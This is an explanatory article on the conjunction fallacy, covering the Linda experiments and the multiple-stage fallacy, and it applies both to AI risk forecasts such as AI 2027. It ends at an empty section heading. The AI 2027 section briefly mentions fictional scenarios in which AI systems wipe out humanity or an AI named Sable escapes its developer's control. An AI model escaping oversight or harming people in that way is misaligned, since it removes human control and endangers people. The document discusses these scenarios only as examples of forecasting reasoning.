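# The conjunction fallacy and its use in judging AI risk scenarios

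## The Linda problem and the dispute over what it shows

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a conjunction, a claim that two or more things are all true, to be more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the early 1980s, and it became one of the best-known findings in research on human judgment. Writers on forecasting, including those who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), have since used it to warn against detailed stories about the future. Forecasters can also make the opposite error, splitting an event into many required steps and multiplying their probabilities to get a figure that is much too low. The warning against detail depends on what the experiments show, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades.

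The most famous of the experiments is the Linda problem. People read a short sketch of an invented woman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The readers then say which of two statements is more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and also takes an active part in the feminist movement.

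Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave this choice to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. 85% of them chose the feminist bank teller, an answer that violates the rules of probability.

### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is the theorem that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone or B alone. Every possible state of affairs in which A and B are both true is also one in which A is true. The probability of a claim is the total probability of the states in which it is true, and no state has a negative probability. The probability of A is therefore the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of any states in which A is true and B is false, so it is at least as high as the probability of "A and B". The same argument applies to B.

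A count shows the same thing. If 100 women fit Linda's description and 5 of them are bank tellers, the feminist bank tellers are whichever of those 5 are also feminists. There may be 4 of them, or 5, but there can't be more than 5, even if 90 of the 100 women are feminists.

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B given A), is the probability of B supposing that A is true. If 4 of the 5 bank tellers are feminists, then P(feminist given bank teller) is 4/5, or 80%. The probability of the conjunction follows by multiplication:

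P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

A conditional probability is at most 1, so multiplying P(A) by it cannot give a larger number. People can easily confuse P(B given A) with P(A and B). A detail can be very likely given the rest of a story (80% here) while the whole story is still improbable (4%).

### Tests of the rival readings

Tversky and Kahneman explained the students' answers by representativeness, which is how well a case matches a stereotype or model. On their account, people judge the match and report it as a probability, and Linda matches a feminist bank teller better than she matches a bank teller. Other psychologists have proposed different mechanisms, but the description of Linda clearly matters. When Tversky and Kahneman removed it and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below its parts.

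People may also give an answer that looks wrong because they misunderstood the question. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the plain option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Neither option then includes the other, so no answer breaks the conjunction rule. To block this reading, Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the plain option. Of 75 students who rated both statements on a nine-point scale, 57% still rated the conjunction higher, compared with 82% on the same scale without the added words. The misreading may therefore explain some of the errors, but not most of them.

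People may also interpret the word "probable" in their own way, but the problem can be posed as a bet, without that word. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on if they could win $10. The feminist bank teller was the choice of 56%, although a bet on the bank teller wins whenever the other bet does.

That bet was hypothetical, but in another experiment some students played for real money. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and a student would win $25 if the sequence he or she had chosen turned up. The important options were RGRRR and GRGRRR (R for red, G for green). GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green in front, so it cannot turn up unless RGRRR does too. But it has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like the product of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students playing for money, 65% bet on GRGRRR. The task contained neither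 "probable" nor "and", so an unusual reading of either word cannot explain the result.

Expert knowledge of the subject did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One entry was a symptom atypical of the condition, such as partial paralysis, and another combined it with a typical symptom, such as shortness of breath. On average over five cases, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination as more probable than the atypical symptom alone. This would have been defensible if they had read each entry as a full list of the patient's symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had read the entries, and 60 said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms too.

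Training in statistics helped, but only in the plainest version of the problem. Among 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight, even doctoral students of decision science at Stanford made the error 85% of the time. Evidently, many people who know the rule do not notice that it applies.

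### What people take "probable" to mean

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who became the main critic of this research, objected to calling such answers errors. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory, partly because some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency, and on that definition a single fact about one woman has no probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people accept this whatever they think about putting a number on it. Their reply is convincing for the conjunction rule, which requires no numbers. Whenever "A and B" is true, A is true, but A can be true when B is not.

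A more serious objection is that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, started from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda is irrelevant, because anyone can answer correctly without reading it. A cooperative listener therefore looks for a meaning that makes the sketch relevant, such as "plausible", which dictionaries list as a sense of "probable". It is reasonable to find a feminist bank teller the more plausible character.

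Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the German word for "probability", as the problem used it, to an imaginary person who did not know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Common choices were "possibility" and "conceivability". This evidence is weakened by the order of the tasks, since the students had already answered and may have been describing how they had judged rather than how they had understood the question.

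A second experiment does not have this weakness. Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked some students how typical Linda was of each category, and then how probable each statement was. The sketch of Linda was already relevant to the first question, and it would be odd to ask the same thing twice, so "probable" had to mean something other than "typical". The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and among students who thought aloud as they worked, it fell from 82% to 27%. Some of the original errors seem to come from how people interpret "probable".

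They also replied that a student might have bet on the number of greens in the die problem and ignored their order. Two greens in six rolls have a probability of 0.082 and one green in five rolls has 0.041, so on that reading the longer sequence is the better bet. Some students may have thought this way. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for each sequence, 76% accepted the argument for the shorter one, and that argument depends on the exact order of the rolls.

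### Counting people instead of judging probabilities

People make the error much less often in a frequency format, where the question is "how many of 100 such people" instead of "how probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem in this form to 20 students, none of whom broke the conjunction rule. In another group, 3 of 23 did.

Tversky and Kahneman had already reported this effect in 1983. They had asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia: how many had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack? When the question asked for percentages, 65% of the students gave the higher figure to the conjunction. When it asked how many of 100 men, 25% did. (The students who erred were not simply estimating the conditional probability of a heart attack given an age over 55. A separate group that Tversky and Kahneman asked for exactly that gave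 a mean of 59%, against 45% for the conjunction among those who had erred.)

Both sides agreed on the effect but disagreed about its cause. Tversky and Kahneman argued that thinking of individual people makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning, while "probable" has several. To separate the two explanations, they tested a version that described 200 women, from whom Linda was drawn at random, but still asked for probabilities. Of 24 students, 16 (67%) broke the rule. In the reverse version, which asked "how many" but gave no total, only 4 of 25 (16%) did. The wording of the question seems to matter more than the mention of a group, although the samples were small.

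Part of the difference comes from the type of answer requested rather than from either explanation. Probability versions usually ask people to rank the statements, while frequency versions ask for an estimate. Error rates in the two formats differ by about 70 percentage points, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed about 30 of those points to the change from ranking to estimating.

In all these frequency experiments, each person saw both the conjunction and its part. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people still judged by resemblance and corrected themselves once they noticed the overlap. They tested this between subjects, with different people judging the conjunction and its part. They told Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and its median answer was in the range from 13 to 20. Another group estimated how many were "bank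 tellers and active feminists", and its median answer was more than 50, so the error returned even though the students were estimating frequencies.

Gigerenzer denied that this violated the rule. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, quotes his reply that the result "is not a violation of internal consistency", because no single person gave both answers. That is correct, but it does not settle much, because finding out whether an added detail raises the probability that people assign requires comparing separate groups in this way. Kahneman and Tversky likened their test to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another although no patient has taken both.

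### The adversarial collaboration and its replication

Ralph Hertwig had another doubt about the Stanford result, because "and" can mean "or" in ordinary speech. For example, a host who invites "friends and colleagues" is also inviting colleagues who aren't friends. Hertwig repeated the test in Munich with 30 students in each group. Out of 1,000 women, they estimated on average 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Almost a third of the students given the "and" version asked the experimenter which meaning he intended.

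Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to an adversarial collaboration, in which they would design further experiments together and Barbara Mellers would arbitrate and collect the data. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the outcome. The main test was the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which cannot easily mean "or". Hertwig expected estimates for it to be no higher than for bank tellers, while Kahneman expected them to be higher.

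Each was right under some conditions. Kahneman's prediction held when people also judged an unrelated category, such as high school teachers. With no other category on the page, the effect disappeared for "and are" but remained for "and", as Hertwig had predicted. It appeared with both phrases when people ranked and estimated a longer list. The two men agreed that other items on the page lead people to make comparisons and make the error more likely. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people do not rely on representativeness.

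Twenty years after the collaboration, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test online with 1,032 people and no additional categories. The table gives each group's average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda.

| Experiment | Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
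|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | one | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | none | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | none | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In the larger sample, the two phrases produced nearly the same estimates, both about twice the estimate for bank tellers. This contradicts the one experiment in which "and are" had removed the effect, and it greatly weakens the idea that people err because they read "and" as "or".

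Another result from the same study was less favorable to Kahneman's side. Both teams also used a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, and asked how many of 100 people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. Mellers and colleagues had found the effect for James in only some of their experiments, and Chandrashekar and colleagues did not find it. Their average estimates were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, as the conjunction rule requires. They suggest that the sketch of James was less effective than the one of Linda. Their participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. This explanation is consistent with representativeness, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The result also means that a vivid sketch with an added detail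 does not always produce the error.

### Payment and discussion

Economists have asked whether people still make the error when they are rewarded for correct answers or can discuss the problem. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-option Linda problem to students in Santa Barbara. Of those who worked alone for a flat fee, 58% chose the feminist bank teller, far fewer than the 85% in the 1983 study. Of those who worked alone and were offered $4 for a correct answer, 33% did. Among students who could first discuss the problem in groups of three, 26% chose it without the reward and 10% with it. Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics.

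Their experiment probably overstates the effect of money. They told the paid students that the question had a correct answer, which is a hint to read "probable" mathematically. The published experiments on payment, with 3,276 participants in total, show a smaller effect when pooled. Payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.40, and the average share of correct answers was 45% without it and 55% with it. Larger rewards had no greater effect than small ones.

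The error thus has no single rate, because how often people make it depends on the problem's wording, the response format, the reward offered and whether people answer alone or with others. The 85% repeated in popular accounts is a high value from one version of the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors and could not estimate how often people make them elsewhere.

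The 2021 result for Linda is hard to explain unless the error is real. Participants did not have to interpret "probable", and the phrase "and are" ruled out reading "and" as "or". Each person judged only one category for Linda, so nothing suggested that "bank tellers" meant bank tellers who were not feminists. Hertwig's remaining objection is that comparisons between groups can mislead, because each group may judge by a different standard. This objection is stronger against vague rating scales than against a count out of 100.

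Payment, discussion and frequency questions have been shown to reduce the error mostly among people who saw both statements. Someone who hears one detailed forecast has no simpler version to compare it with. The professional forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1982 each saw only one scenario, and they too gave the more detailed scenario a higher probability.

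## Why added detail makes a scenario more convincing

The forecasters were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The average answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

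The forecasters also estimated the probability of a fall in oil consumption, and 245 students in British Columbia estimated the probability of a deadly flood. Each person saw only one version of an event, and the version that included a cause always got the higher estimate.

| Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | Soviet invasion of Poland |
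| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% | Dramatic rise in oil prices |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | Earthquake in California |

An earthquake in California is only one of many possible causes of such a flood, so the detailed version should have received a lower probability, not a higher one.

### Whether the cause was news

Each participant saw only one version, so every participant may have been consistent. An analyst who had not thought of Poland might realize on reading the question that a crisis there could end diplomatic relations. That analyst could reasonably assign a probability of 0.47% to the invasion and the break, and a higher one, say 0.6%, to a break for any reason. Nick Tarleton raised this objection in a comment on *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

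Some of the 1983 results fit the objection. The effect was weaker for oil than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this was because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what he might have done. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% thought it more likely than drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive has this effect when the motive is plausible but does not come to mind on its own.

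People can also overlook things they already know. Students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Other students estimated that the same pages would contain only about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing". They all knew plenty of "ing" words, but the single letter did not remind them of any. The analysts in Istanbul probably knew that a crisis in Poland was possible, because the country had been under martial law since December 1981, but they may not have connected such a crisis with diplomatic relations.

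If the objection is right, only the forecasters who saw the plain version made a mistake. A break for any reason must be at least as probable as an invasion followed by a break, so either 0.14% was less than a third of what it should have been for the break alone, or 0.47% was more than three times too high for the invasion and break together. The experiment cannot show which group was wrong, so it leaves open whether forecasters should raise their estimates of plain outcomes or lower their estimates of detailed ones. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence either way when the probabilities are this low.

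The objection cannot explain errors by people who see the conjunction and its parts side by side. In one such problem, Peter is a runner whose best time for the mile this season is 4:06. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students to rank several outcomes of his next race, including these:

- He runs the mile in under 4 minutes.
- He runs the second half-mile in under 1:55.
- He does both.

Of these students, 76% ranked the conjunction above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both.

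### What the rival explanations predict

To explain forecasts, Tversky and Kahneman added a second mechanism, related to representativeness but based on causes. People find it easier to judge how likely a break in diplomatic relations would be if there were an invasion than to judge how likely it is that both will happen. The first probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate of the second.

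Tversky and Kahneman tested how much the link between two details matters. They asked 115 students about Mr. F., a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, the man over 55 was someone unrelated, Mr. G. The separate probabilities were the same, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

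This result is a problem for the theory that people average the probabilities of the parts. Averaging explains why a likely detail can make up for an unlikely one, but not why the error rate falls when the two facts concern different men. The runner problem is even harder to explain by averaging, because an average cannot be higher than both of the numbers being averaged.

Another theory is that people judge confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises or lowers the probability of a claim. Suppose the sketch of Linda lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2% to 1%, and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.3% to 0.6%. The sketch supports the second claim and counts against the first, although the first is still more probable. In *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007) proposed that wrong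 answers usually come from sound judgments of confirmation.

The confirmation and averaging accounts predict different effects for details that are very likely but irrelevant. Linda almost certainly owns an umbrella, so averaging that detail with "bank teller" should raise the estimate. On the confirmation account, the detail should add nothing, because her student politics don't support it. Confirmation is harder to distinguish from representativeness, because Tversky and Kahneman counted a trait as representative if it was much more common in one group than in others.

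Some psychologists reject both ideas and argue that people follow probability theory but make random errors. Suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and misread each case with probability d. For an event with true probability p, the average estimate is then:

(1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is 0.1, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a probability of 4% gets 13.2%. The averages stay in the right order, although individuals will sometimes reverse it. Such random error can explain why some people break the conjunction rule, but not why most people do in the Linda problem, or why the group averages were reversed in Istanbul. The theory can explain those results only with the further assumption that people make more random errors when they judge conjunctions.

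Other theorists use the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In their models, considering one question changes the state of mind in which a person considers the next. A simple version represents states of mind as directions, and the probability of moving from one to another is the squared cosine of the angle between them. If the impression of Linda is at 0°, "feminist" at 30° and "bank teller" at 80°, going directly to "bank teller" has a probability of 3%. Going to "feminist" first has a probability of 75%, and going from there to "bank teller" has a probability of 41%, so the whole sequence has a probability of 31%. As in the Linda result, the conjunction is rated more probable than "bank teller" alone. But the sequence can never be more probable than its first step, so the simple model cannot explain why 48% of students ranked the runner's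 conjunction above both parts.

In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) used numbers instead of personalities to test for the fallacy. They described a game in which a single player wins by drawing a chip of the right color, while a team of two wins only if both members do. One member of the team always had the same chance as the single player, so the team could never have the better chance. The table shows how many students still gave the team a higher chance of winning.

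| Single player's chance | Team members' chances | Chance that both succeed | Errors among 82 students | Errors among 76 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% and 25% | 19% | 20% | 28% |
| 75% | 75% and 75% | 56% | 27% | 42% |
| 25% | 25% and 25% | 6% | 31% | 43% |
| 25% | 25% and 75% | 19% | 60% | 72% |

Marshall and Meins interpreted a likely win as a "representative" one and took the pattern as support for Tversky and Kahneman. Other theories fit the pattern at least as well. One is that people average the team members' chances. That average (50%) is higher than the single player's chance only in the last row, where most of the errors occurred. Random error would also produce more mistakes when the true chances are close, as in the last row, but it should not push the error rate as high as 72%. Tversky and Kahneman had allowed for averaging in problems that state the probabilities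 as numbers.

Marshall and Meins also asked the 76 students to think aloud, which slows people down. Errors about people's characteristics fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.82 out of 3, but errors about chips did not fall significantly. The drop is weak evidence that thinking aloud reduces errors, because the students always thought aloud in the second round, when they also judged different characters. Probably no single mechanism produces all conjunction errors. The results for causes and motives are the most relevant to stories about the future, since such stories usually explain each event by an earlier one.

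### Yudkowsky's advice about details

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a lawyer who guesses at a missing motive, or a political analyst who adds plausible causes, makes a story more coherent but less probable. They illustrated this with a line from *The Mikado* in which Pooh-Bah defends the invented details that give "artistic verisimilitude" to an unconvincing story. Yudkowsky later used the same line as the epigraph of *Burdensome Details*.

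A draft of his chapter on biases and global risks (2006) predates the essay, so he had been working on the subject for at least a year. In September 2007 he published three posts on the subject within days. The first, *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007), describes the Istanbul experiment and invites readers to count the details in their favorite futurist's predictions. *Conjunction Controversy* (2007) defends representativeness, citing a correlation of 0.99 between people's rankings of how well each statement fits Linda and how probable it is. He concedes there that a correlation is not proof. The correlation also does not rule out confirmation as the explanation, since a claim that the sketch supports will usually also fit it.

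*Burdensome Details* discusses what the forecasters in Istanbul could have done, given that each saw only one version. Yudkowsky recommended that they treat the word "and" as a warning and lower their estimates substantially. They could also have thought of other reasons for a break in relations. His main advice was to ask of each detail in a story, "How do we know this detail?" Evidence for one detail is not enough to support the whole story. If someone predicts a nanotechnological war that starts when China rejects an arms control agreement, evidence that such weapons are possible does not show that China will be the country to reject it.

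He also suggested adding up improbabilities in bits, where each bit halves the probability. In his example, it is 1 bit improbable that President Reagan will cut support to local governments and 4 bits improbable that he will support unwed mothers. Both together are 5 bits improbable, a probability of 1 in 32. This sum is correct only if the two policies are independent. Otherwise the second figure has to be the improbability of the second policy given the first, which may be much smaller or larger. A detail that follows almost automatically from the rest of a story adds very little improbability.

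One reader of *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out a limit to all such advice. People who know about the bias still don't know what estimate they would have given for a simpler version of the scenario, or which of the two estimates would have been wrong. Asking for the evidence behind a detail avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to guess how biased they are.

The finished chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), applies the idea to spending. Yudkowsky suggested that people might pay more to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China than to build a defense against such attacks from anyone, although the general defense is more useful. He cited an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which business students said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance on a trip to Thailand. The average was $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90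 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip.

The chapter also warns that detail can make people feel too safe. A reassurance that depends on five separate things all going well is itself a conjunction, and its detail may make it sound more convincing. Human extinction could happen in many ways, including some that nobody has foreseen, and people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes like this. For example, if there are seven independent dangers, each with a probability of 10%, the probability that at least one occurs is 52%.

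### AI 2027 and other stories about AI

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In it, AI systems begin to automate AI research in 2027, progress speeds up enormously, and the United States and China race for the lead. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI systems wipe out humanity, and a more hopeful one in which development slows down.

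The authors wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and also that they were depicting "one of many possible futures". These statements are compatible, since the most likely of a very large number of stories can still be very unlikely. They chose to be concrete because claims about the future are often too vague to check. Tversky and Kahneman had recognized this benefit. In their example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than a forecast of 3% to 12%, but it can be more useful. Tversky and Kahneman also accepted scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination and to show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

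In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended the method by pointing to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He thought it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. That is a good record for a forecast of general developments, but it doesn't show that every detail was right. A reader looking back at one successful scenario also doesn't see how many others failed.

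Critics can object that such a story makes its conclusion feel more likely than the evidence justifies. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described *AI 2027* as something close to carefully researched science fiction. In an earlier comment on *Burdensome Details*, a reader named Richard argued that most detailed scenarios mean "something like this will happen", just as *Frankenstein* illustrates the danger of reckless experiments, but that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

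The date in the title caused this kind of confusion. Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that he expected AI to be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think the event will probably happen later. For example, the forecaster might give 2027 a probability of 20% and each later year less than that, but give the later years 70% in total.

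Concrete predictions made it possible to check the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Such scores depend on judgment. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low score for how much AI speeds up researchers came mostly from a revised view of how large the speedup had been at the start, not of how fast it was growing.

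In 2025 the authors expected too much too soon, whereas most forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that forecasters with excellent records on geopolitical questions had underestimated it even more.

The team that wrote the scenario has since moved its forecasts closer to the scenario's dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly again in August. By then the team had also published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

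The largest change came in November. The research organization METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

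Yudkowsky has also published a detailed story about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Nate Soares. In the story, an AI named Sable escapes its developer's control and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration of how this could happen, and they argue that the ending is much easier to predict than the route. Publishing the story is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice about details as long as the argument for the ending does not depend on it.

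The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate stories that lead to it:

P(outcome) = P(story 1) + P(story 2) + P(story 3) + …

The stories here are detailed enough that no two can both be true. If 100 of them end in an AI takeover and each has a probability of 0.1%, the probability of a takeover is 10%. Showing that one of them is nearly impossible lowers the total by at most 0.1 percentage points. For the same reason, describing one of them vividly does not show that the total is high.

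Some details matter more than others because many stories share them. If China were removed from *AI 2027*, another country could take its place, or a single company could build the same systems without a rival. But if AI cannot speed up AI research very much, every story that depends on a rapid acceleration fails. The 2026 updates provide evidence that this acceleration has begun, but hardly any about whether AI systems would later turn against people.

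## When splitting a forecast into stages misleads

Forecasters often turn a story about the future into a chain of stages, estimate the probability of each stage and multiply the results. The chain rule justifies this method. It is the theorem that the probability of several events together is the first one's probability times each later one's, given all the earlier ones. For four events:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A and B and C)

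The rule holds whether or not the events influence each other, but multiplying P(A), P(B), P(C) and P(D) without the conditions generally gives the right answer only if the events are independent.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015, Nate Silver, the founder of the statistical news site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed the stages Trump would have to survive, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* names as free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six factors of 0.5 gives 1.6%.

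By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that he would pass the remaining two. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75%, and he won it.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky accepted that a low probability might have been reasonable in August, but he did not accept the 25%. He suspected that Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, when Silver should have imagined a Trump who had already been winning for months. Those wins would have meant that Silver had misjudged the candidate or the voters.

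The gap between 25% and 75% for the last two stages is strong evidence for this criticism, but not proof. People betting in March knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, while Silver's estimate had to cover every way he might have passed them. Better conditioning in the last two stages alone would not have fixed the forecast, because 75% for those two together and 50% for each of the other four still gives only 4.7%.

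Silver published his own account in May 2016. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote that "we didn't just get unlucky" and that the big mistake was relying on educated guesses instead of a statistical model. He still thought that history had made Trump an underdog, but that there had been too few past nominations to justify such a low number. He also said he had "over-learned" a lesson from the previous election. He had criticized experts for dismissing Herman Cain, another outsider, too confidently, but Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver then dismissed Trump with the same overconfidence.

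Silver suggested that a starting probability of 10% to 12% would have been better. Sam Wang, who ran a rival election site at Princeton, discussed that figure in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). To get 12% with a 75% chance of passing the last two stages, the first four would have needed about 63% each. If Silver's revised figure is right, the early numbers were therefore also too low. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) instead blamed motivated reasoning, saying that Silver's team disliked Trump and was slow to accept the evidence from polls.

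Silver warned against concluding too much from a single surprise, and one nomination isn't enough to tell whether the 2% estimate was wrong. The case is useful mainly because the stages show how the estimate was calculated.

### The errors behind the low number

Someone commits the multiple-stage fallacy when they list many stages on the way to an outcome, multiply their probabilities and get a number that is much too low. Yudkowsky first called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people can commit it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy. He traced the low number to several errors.

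One mistake in splitting a forecast into stages is failing to condition each stage's probability on the success of the earlier ones. People who know the chain rule can still make this mistake, because people who imagine a surprising success tend to change their other beliefs less than they would if they had seen it happen.

Another error is treating optional stages as required. Suppose a project needs money from either a foundation or a government, and each will independently agree with a probability of 50%. The probability that at least one agrees is 75%, but a forecaster who lists both grants as necessary stages gets 25%. Yudkowsky did not think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital counts the endgame stage as an example, because Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention. Leaving that stage out would have raised the forecast only from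 1.6% to 3.1%.

People also avoid probabilities near 1. If each of ten stages has a conditional probability of 95%, the outcome has a probability of about 60%. Someone who considers any figure above 80% overconfident will put the outcome at 11% or less. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster needed about 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who have read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to give such numbers. Given that reluctance, a skeptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing more stages.

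Failing to condition can produce a large error even if every stage looks reasonable by itself. Suppose that an outcome requires five stages and that each looks 50% likely. A hidden factor, such as the loyalty of a candidate's supporters, makes every stage 90% likely in half of all cases and 10% likely in the other half. Apart from this factor, the stages are independent. Multiplying 0.5 five times gives 3%, but the true probability is about 30%:

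0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

The chain rule gives the same answer, because each success is evidence that the factor is favorable.

| Stage | Probability that the factor is favorable, given the earlier successes | Probability of passing the stage, given the earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 90.0% |

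After only two successes, a forecaster should be almost certain that the factor is favorable. Even so, the conjunction rule limits the probability of the whole outcome to 50%, the probability of its least likely stage. Dependence between stages can also make simple multiplication give too high a figure. If success at one stage uses up money needed for the next, the next stage's conditional probability is lower than it looks.

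### Kaufman's defense of his cryonics estimate

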